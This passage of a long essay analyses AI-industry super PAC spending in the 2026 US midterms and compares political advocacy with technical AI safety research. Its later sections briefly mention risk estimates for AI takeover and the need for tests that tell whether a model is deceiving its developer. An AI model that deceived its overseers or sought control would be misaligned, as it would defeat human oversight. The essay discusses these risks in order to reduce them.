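However, a seat that is safe in November may have had a close primary. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* describes Leading the Future's plan to spend $1.5 million in three reliably Republican districts where its candidates faced primary challengers. In such districts, the primary is the contest money can influence. Leading the Future did most of its direct spending in primaries, so ignoring every safe seat would be as misleading as counting them all as victories.

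### The contested races

On 29 October, Matt Sledge of the Intercept published the best breakdown of the spending. He found that the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, had spent $50.7 million in primaries and that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, 31 percent of it in races that forecasters rated competitive, and Public First had spent $1.1 million.

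The table lists nine races where the outcome was in some doubt or a network spent heavily. It includes Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that two Democratic operatives formed in June to oppose Leading the Future.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million from Leading the Future and a linked super PAC for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Over $500,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Buckhout lost |
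| Montana, 1st district | Over $500,000 from Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (Republican), and over $1 million from Guardrails Alliance against him | Flint lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Over $300,000 from Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); Public First backed Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First backed Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | Rutinel won |
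| New York, 12th district, Democratic primary | Over $8 million from Leading the Future against Bores, and over $13 million from Public First for him | Bores lost |
| North Carolina, 4th district, Democratic primary | Over $1.6 million from Public First for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| California, 11th district | $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting Wiener (Democrat) | Wiener won |
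| California, 34th district | Over $1 million from Guardrails Alliance against Jimmy Gomez (Democrat) | Gomez lost |

Democrats won all five races against Republicans, regardless of which network supported which candidate. Leading the Future backed three Republicans who lost and Moskowitz, who won. Public First backed Singer, who lost, and Rutinel, who won. UA.News reported the same pattern beyond these races, with several of Public First's Republicans losing and its Democrats doing better.

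A national swing to the Democrats would produce these results without help from AI donors. *How Democrats destroyed Turning Point's 'Red Wall' in the midterms* attributes the swing to President Trump's falling approval, the cost of living and an unpopular war in Iran. In Arizona, the swing extended even to the race for state mine inspector, which a Democrat was on course to win for the first time in half a century.

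Opponents of the industry mention Graham's defeat more than any other result. Trump had carried South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, and she got 46.5 percent of the vote, so the state moved as much as 25 points against her party. Carson said her loss proved that "being pro-data center can't help you". But $4.8 million of advertising in the final weeks is unlikely to have caused or prevented much of a swing that large. Leading the Future also entered the race because she was in trouble, so its help may have been more useful than the result suggests.

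To isolate the effect of the money, a researcher would compare these candidates with others of the same party in similar districts where neither network spent anything. If Republicans with industry money lost ground at the same rate as Republicans without it, the money probably did little. Elon Musk's spending would complicate the comparison, because he put more than $445 million into the election, nearly four times what the two AI networks spent combined.

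Races within one party are a cleaner test, because a swing between the parties can't decide them. Both California races were between members of the same party, which can happen because the state sends the top two candidates to the general election whatever their party. Across these races and the two primaries, the side that wants stricter rules got the result it wanted in three of the four. Four races are too few to prove anything, and Foushee's is weaker evidence than it looks, because her opponent was a progressive who might well have supported AI rules too.

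### What an elected ally delivers

Wiener and Rutinel will enter the House in the majority, and both have already written AI laws. Wiener is probably the most useful ally that advocates of frontier AI rules gained in November. He knows the subject from writing SB 1047 and SB 53, and he came back with the second bill after the governor vetoed the first.

The cost-effectiveness of Public First's $3 million depends on how close the race was. If the money raised his chance of winning by five percentage points, and his election is worth the two basis points that Neyman assigned to Bores's, the network paid $30 million per basis point, which is below the $100 million benchmark for a good bet. If he was so far ahead that the money added only half a percentage point, the cost was $300 million per basis point. Both figures assume that his opponent would have done nothing useful about AI.

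Rutinel's victory is less clearly relevant to existential risk, because the Colorado law he helped write dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. Public First also backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Her bill is much more closely related to extinction, but she has attracted far less attention.

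Some of the winning candidates Leading the Future backed gave it less than it might have hoped for. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. He had signalled support for an "AI bill of rights" proposed by Governor Ron DeSantis. Public First had also run advertisements for Donalds, citing his apparent opposition to pre-emption, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

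Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, also called for federal guardrails after he won. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May the group endorsed three Democrats who had all said AI needed regulation. These endorsements were not necessarily mistakes, because a politician can want regulation and still prefer one federal law to fifty state ones. But winners don't have to agree with a super PAC that supported them, and its main influence over politicians is the chance that it will spend for or against them in the next election.

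### Blocking and passing bills

Donors who want to stop a bill need much less from their allies than donors who want to pass one, because a bill can fail in the House, in the Senate or by presidential veto. A bill with a 70 percent chance of surviving each stage would become law about a third of the time. Opponents can also trade their votes for changes that weaken the bill. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, made the same point after the election, saying that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

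This helps Leading the Future only partly, because its funders want Congress to override state AI laws as well as refrain from regulating AI itself, and an override also needs 60 votes. If each side blocks the other, the laws in California, New York and Illinois remain in force. Public First would prefer that outcome to pre-emption without safeguards, but it would still fall far short of Anthropic's goal of giving governments the power to block dangerous models.

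### Whether the spending cancels out

Election spending can provoke more spending from the other side, in which case donors on both sides may spend their money without changing anything. Leading the Future's launch prompted the creation of Public First, and its attacks on Bores brought in more money for its opponents. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time Bores lost, which was a quarter of its total by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

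If opponents add *r* dollars for every dollar a donor gives, and a dollar works equally well on each side, the donation has only 1 − *r* of its original effect. Neyman's 10 percent discount amounts to an *r* of 0.1, which gave his launch-day price of $85,000 for each percentage point added to Bores's chances. The price would have been about $153,000 with an *r* of 0.5 and $765,000 with an *r* of 0.9. If *r* is above 1, the donation helps the other side.

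*r* should exclude money that opponents would have spent anyway. Leading the Future had announced more than $100 million before Public First existed, so a large part of its spending can't have been a response to Public First. A donation can be worth making even if it only offsets this kind of spending, because the spending would otherwise have had its full effect.

Carson told NOTUS that Public First's spending was meant to reassure candidates that they need not fear the "Death Star" if they engage with AI policy. If that works, much of the benefit will come from legislators whom nobody attacked, so it won't show up in a count of winners and losers. The effects of Leading the Future's threats can also go uncounted, since a legislator who quietly drops a bill never appears in the spending records.

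Some politicians were not intimidated by super PACs. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI bill the White House had opposed, criticised AI super PACs during his campaign and won his primary for the state senate, Axios reported in June. Cryptocurrency super PACs had helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, their best-known victim, in 2024, but he won a seat back two years later after a campaign that drew on voters' unease about data centres.

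The escalation also slowed after the summer. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) predicted that the biggest spending would come in the autumn, but Leading the Future still had $34 million at the end of October. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected, and Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said he would not donate again. The backlash over Bores cost the industry's side some of its money and raised more for the other side. Leading the Future says it will keep spending in 2028, so the slowdown may not last.

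### The risk of belonging to one party

Winning elections may also leave campaigners' cause tied to one party, which would give the other party's supporters a reason to reject it, however strong the evidence. This danger was small when the networks started. A survey in late 2025 found that nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) described the worry as not tied to either party.

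A year later the Democrats had a stronger claim to the issue. Dozens of them won on platforms critical of the technology industry. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, urging his party to make protection from "AI billionaires" a top priority. The industry's largest donors had given mainly to Republicans. The Republicans Public First backed did worse than the Democrats it backed, so the group also has fewer new allies in the party it most needs to persuade.

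Voters are less divided than this suggests. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. If 55 percent of respondents had voted Democratic and all of them agreed, more than a quarter of the rest must have agreed too, and the true share is surely higher. Republican politicians have noticed. While Trump was praising data centres, his super PAC sent a mailer accusing a Democrat in North Carolina of supporting them, according to Popular Information's *Trump praises data centers — while his super PAC trashes them*.

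That mailer was about data centres, and so was much of the public anger. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of electricity bills. Cheaper power might satisfy these people without making any AI system safer. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia did mention extinction in his election-night victory speech, saying that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning of it. Ossoff is a Democrat, and Republicans who hear the warning mainly from Democrats may discount it.

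Partisanship matters more for passing a new law than for keeping an old one. Senate Democrats can easily block pre-emption on their own, but to pass a frontier AI law they will need some Republican votes and the president's signature, just after beating his party in an election where they campaigned against his AI policy.

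## Choosing between political work and technical or institutional work

Someone who accepts that politics can work still has to decide whether it is the best use of their money or career. People who make this comparison usually consider how large the effect could be, how likely one more person or dollar is to bring it about, how crowded the work is, whether they would be good at it, and what harm it might do.

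### The case for political work

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he argues that experts already know many ways to make AI safer but companies and governments aren't using them, so extra effort does more good in advocacy than in research. He asks readers to discount his view because CeSIA does this kind of advocacy.

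He cites SaferAI, a group that rates how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 35 percent. A company that adopted every good practice already in use at any of its competitors would score 59 percent. He also quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who once thought that preventing misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) would take a brilliant insight. Shlegeris now sees "a list of 40 things" that would remove much of the problem, but doubts that companies have the time or willingness to do many of them.

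SaferAI's ratings support the case for research as well as advocacy. The top-scoring company would gain 24 points by copying the best current practice, but the remaining 41 points are for things that no company does yet. Some of these may need only money, while others may need methods that nobody has invented. Segerie says that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe.

He thinks policy depends on perhaps 100 to 1,000 people worldwide, most of whom have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. Forty members of the US Congress have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, and that number has doubled roughly every five and a half months since early 2023. He counts only about three who push for safety even when it goes somewhat against their own interests. The rapid growth slightly weakens his argument for more advocacy, because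 it happened while few people were doing that work, and members may simply have been following the news.

In Brussels, companies have much better access than campaigners. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics.

Segerie also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader used an AI model to recheck the submissions and found 108, or 7 percent, that raised loss of control using different words. Segerie then looked at 64 of the most likely candidates and counted about nine that described extinction or near-extinction. The officials running the consultation had therefore heard about loss of control more often than his first count implied, but rarely about extinction.

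### What a strong agreement might be worth

The largest numbers in the case for politics come from Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who estimated the risk of an AI takeover under several levels of effort. In Plan D, which is roughly today's situation, about ten people inside each company try to put safety measures in place, and he put the risk at about 45 percent. In Plan A, governments slow development by enforcing a strong international agreement, and he put it at about 7 percent. According to Segerie, Greenblatt has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19 percent, which reduces the estimated benefit of moving from D to A from 38 percentage points to 26.

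Greenblatt has a good forecasting record. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Greenblatt was the second most accurate AI forecaster of 2025 among 413 entries. But a contest can only score predictions that are settled before it ends, so it can't score an estimate of takeover risk. Greenblatt's Plan A figure also nearly tripled between versions.

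Even so, a reduction of 26 percentage points is 2,600 basis points, or 1,300 times the reduction Neyman estimates from electing Alex Bores. No one has measured how much advocacy would raise the chance of Plan A. If $5 million of advocacy raised it by one hundredth of a percentage point, it would lower the risk by 0.26 basis points. That would cost about $19 million per basis point, well below the $100 million benchmark for a good bet. If it raised the chance by a tenth as much, the cost would be about $190 million per basis point, above the benchmark.

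Part of the 26 points should also go to research, because a slowdown helps partly by giving researchers time to find and apply safety methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting work on superintelligence only until developers can build it safely, so without technical work the halt would have to be permanent.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Greenblatt helped produce, gives an idea of how much politics Plan A would need. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this delay but does not predict it. One reader pointed out that the scenario seems to assume political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028.

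Yudkowsky thinks that measures short of a worldwide ban would achieve almost nothing. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that blocking one coal plant leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, but shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of the people at risk, because the other researchers would carry on and everyone would die slightly later. He proposes that governments collect specialised AI chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

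Segerie, by contrast, thinks each step towards Plan A is worthwhile, and this disagreement affects what a donor should fund. If he is right, a disclosure law like California's SB 53 has some value of its own. In Yudkowsky's view, such a law, or a safety method that one company adopts, matters only if it makes a worldwide ban more likely. His position depends on his belief that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. People who think a careful company has a fair chance of building it safely should expect partial measures to help.

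### Researchers and advocates

Segerie takes his staffing figures from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy until it closed. In 2025 Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in American AI governance (laws, standards and other policy), or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He argued that even an excellent policy idea changes nothing unless someone in politics champions it. He treated the value of governance work as the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy.

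His formula gives a rough guide to how far the balance should shift. If quality rises in proportion to the number of researchers, and power in proportion to the number of advocates, the product of the two is largest when the groups are equal, with about 129 people in each. It is then 48 percent higher than it is now. Segerie suggests equal numbers, or perhaps even three advocates per researcher, but on this formula three to one would be only 11 percent better than the present balance. To justify going that far, he would need to show that new policy research adds little to the ideas already available.

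Green-Lowe's argument is also narrower than the title of Segerie's post suggests. He was criticizing policy papers that no legislator acts on, so his argument gives technical researchers little reason to switch to political work. He thought they faced a real lack of knowledge, and that good technical ideas mostly spread on their own because other engineers want to use them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, gave up most of its technical research. When MIRI (2024) explained its new strategy, one reader summed up the logic as "If we can't speed up alignment work, we have to slow down capabilities work." The reader also wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge would have the skills for policy and outreach.

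MIRI did mainly technical research from 2000 until about 2022. It now has one team that warns the public about superintelligence and another that drafts treaties and advises officials. According to MIRI (2025), its book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list, and several members of Congress said it had affected their thinking. MIRI says it doesn't yet know how much of this will lead to action. Its 2026 budget of about $8 million included $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, much of it on governance.

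Donors gave MIRI's new strategy a mixed reception. MIRI sought $6 million in December 2025 and received $3.4 million, including matching funds. But opinion in the field has moved toward that strategy. In a February 2026 survey cited by Segerie, advocacy, policy and governance were AI safety leaders' top priorities.

### The case for technical work

A legislature can require companies to test their models, but somebody has to invent tests that work. Illinois's new auditors, for example, will need ways to tell whether a model is deceiving its developer. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of the research group METR, describes METR's job as prototyping the auditing system that an agreement like Plan A would rely on. This makes METR's work useful to campaigners as well as engineers.

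One of Segerie's readers worried that campaigners may spend years getting the wrong test into law. If AI systems start to learn continually after release, a model that passes a test in January may behave differently by June. Segerie replied that researchers can design evaluations to detect when current methods stop working. He added that companies won't volunteer data that would justify restricting them, so governments have to demand it. His reply supports both technical and political work, since researchers would have to design the evaluations before a government could demand the results.

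The same reader thought plans are mostly useful after a crisis has changed what politicians will accept. Segerie answered that politicians adopt the plans of people they already trust. Nunn–Lugar supports both points, because Carter had a study ready and already knew the senators.

Technical work is also attractive because a company can use the results without waiting for a majority in Congress. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that developers who can't guarantee a safe model can still focus on catching and correcting misalignment. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, set out a technical programme to prevent both misuse and misalignment. Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these AI systems, so their researchers have a reason to favour solutions that let development continue. These researchers are also close to the people who would put the solutions into practice.

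*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, an older post, describes when research could make politics unnecessary. An alignment tax is the extra money or time needed to make an AI system safe. If the tax is low enough, most developers may accept it voluntarily. They might adopt a filter that adds 1 percent to running costs, but they almost certainly would not accept a six-month delay before each release.

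Even cheap methods can spread slowly. Segerie gives the example of constitutional classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests. More than a year after the paper describing them came out, other companies still had no ready-made version to install, so small safety teams had to build their own. Writing that software would be useful direct work that requires no new law.

Burdensome precautions require more trust in the companies. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* sets out a technical plan for a scenario in which a responsible company is ahead of its rivals and will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. Persuading one company's leaders may be easier than persuading 60 senators. But four leading developers have weakened or dropped promises to pause, so it would be unwise to count on a company making such sacrifices.

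*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* compares strategies by how many conditions each one needs. It says that Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher prefer an international halt partly because it depends on the fewest. Counting conditions is a useful check, since three independent conditions that each have a 50% chance will all hold only one time in eight. But a plan with one very unlikely condition can be less likely to succeed than a plan with three likely ones, and an agreement between the United States and China may be very unlikely.

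Political gains are also easier to reverse than scientific ones. When officials cancelled mRNA vaccine projects in 2025, scientists still knew how to design the vaccines. But research can also do harm, because a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably makes it a better product, which could speed up the AI race.

Personal fit may matter more than any of this for many people. For a researcher who is ten times as productive as average but would be only an average lobbyist, switching makes sense only if average lobbyists do at least ten times as much good as average researchers. Even a sceptical reader of Segerie's post accepted that many researchers below the top tier should switch if they were reasonably good at advocacy. Segerie thinks that standard is lower than most people assume.

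He also expects AI to take over more of the research but not the work of building agreement between people, which would make human advocates relatively more valuable. He may be right about routine experiments, but if AI systems do the safety research, people with technical skills will have to check whether the results are trustworthy.

### Government AI institutes

Some useful work is neither campaigning nor laboratory research. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists standards and monitoring, information security, and carefully run AI projects alongside alignment research. Government institutes now do part of the monitoring.

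Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce the government announced in 2023. By 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, although most of the leading developers are American.

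Both institutes were set up to test models with the developers' agreement, and neither had the power to block a release. Their staff can still do good, because a company that learns of a flaw before release can fix it. An official tester's warning may also carry more weight than a campaigner's, as the British institute's letter to Andy Burnham apparently did.

The EU's AI Office has more legal power, since it can fine developers under the AI Act. Segerie doubts it will use this power much without political pressure, citing the EU's weak enforcement of its social media law. A talented person may therefore achieve more at an institute that has fewer powers but uses them.

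Institutional work also depends on politics. Someone had to persuade the British government to set up its AI safety institute, and a later government could cut the institute's budget. In 2025, the Trump administration removed "safety" from the American institute's name and gave it more responsibility for helping American companies compete.

### Where the money goes

Funders' spending is hard to divide between politics and research because one grant to a think tank can pay for both a paper and the meetings where its staff present it. In February 2025, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. Public First alone spent more than that on the 2026 midterms, by its own count.

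Elections are therefore no longer a neglected way to influence AI policy. Talking to officials may still be neglected, because ControlAI's American team was tiny and Segerie argues that super PACs rarely reach the officials and advisers he has in mind. A donor judging how crowded politics is should look at elections, lobbying and publicity separately.

Segerie blames the shortage of advocates partly on status, which he says is easier to gain through research. He also thinks funders wrongly see a second group with the same message as redundant. He argues that officials are more likely to believe a warning after hearing it from several independent people, but his evidence on repetition comes mostly from advertising and the news media, so it may not apply to ministers. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving has similarly argued that many people joining research organisations would do more good in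 groups that recruit and train others.

Tax law probably explains part of the imbalance. American charities cannot support candidates and can do only limited lobbying, and private foundations cannot earmark grants for lobbying. Foundations can therefore fund research much more easily than campaigns. This strengthens the case for individuals to give to politics, because they can fund candidates and lobbying directly, which foundations cannot do.

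### Donations on the public record

Public disclosure is a drawback of political donations that gifts to research don't have. Once a donor has given a federal candidate more than $200 in an election cycle, the campaign must report the donor's name, employer and occupation, and anyone can search the records online. ActBlue, the Democratic fundraising service, reports smaller gifts too.

An administration can check donation records when it chooses political appointees, and may reject someone who gave to the other party. The law protects applicants for ordinary civil service jobs from this, but a public donation could still make legislators or officials less willing to trust the donor. The risk is greatest for policy experts who need to work with both parties.

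Suppose someone gave $3,500 to Bores in April 2026. On Neyman's estimates, the gift lowered existential risk by about 0.0002 basis points. Suppose the donor also hoped for a government job in which they could lower the risk by 0.05 basis points, and the public record of the donation cut their chance of getting it by one percentage point. The expected loss is 0.0005 basis points, two and a half times the gain. On launch day, the same gift would have lowered the risk by about 0.0008 basis points, slightly more than the expected loss.

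Both the value of the job and the one-point penalty are guesses. A software engineer who will never apply for a government job can ignore them. Before donating, someone planning a career in Washington should probably ask people who have worked there.

### One sum, three uses

The table compares three ways to spend $350,000 on reducing existential risk from AI. The campaign's cost is Neyman's figure from April 2026, and the other assumptions are invented for illustration.

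| Use of $350,000 | Assumptions | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign for the House | Raises the candidate's chance by 1 percentage point; victory is worth 2 basis points | 0.02 basis points |
| One lobbyist for a year | Raises the chance of a federal AI law by 0.1 percentage points; the law is worth 50 basis points | 0.05 basis points |
| One researcher for a year | 1,000 researchers lower the risk by 500 basis points in five years; one more does 30 percent as much as the average | 0.03 basis points |

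A thousand people working for five years make 5,000 researcher-years, so the average researcher-year lowers the risk by 0.1 basis points. Another researcher adds only 30 percent of that average because others have already taken the best projects, so the researcher's figure is 0.03 basis points per year.

The lobbyist ranks first, but fairly small changes to the assumptions would erase the lead. If the lobbyist raises the chance of a law by only 0.05 percentage points rather than 0.1, the expected benefit falls to 0.025 basis points, below the researcher's 0.03. No realistic experiment could distinguish between those two effects on the law's chances. If the law instead had a one-in-five chance of doing as much harm as it was meant to do good, the lobbyist's expected benefit would fall to 0.03 basis points, the same as the researcher's.

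An unusually good researcher who matches the field's average would lower the risk by 0.1 basis points, twice as much as the lobbyist. The campaign could instead come first at Neyman's launch-day price of $85,000 per point, because the same money would have bought about four points and lowered the risk by 0.08 basis points. But if the opponent would do 90 percent as much good as the favoured candidate, the reduction falls to 0.008 basis points and the campaign is last again.

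The estimates in these rows also depend on one another. If the law requires tests that don't work yet, it might be worth only 25 basis points, which would put the lobbyist behind the researcher. If companies ignore half of the useful research until a law forces them to use it, the researcher's figure falls by half. A foundation can respond by funding both lobbying and research, as far as it legally can.

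Someone choosing a career usually has to pick between political work and technical or institutional work. They can find out whether they are good at the work by spending a few months in a policy office or a laboratory, though they can't measure what a law would be worth.
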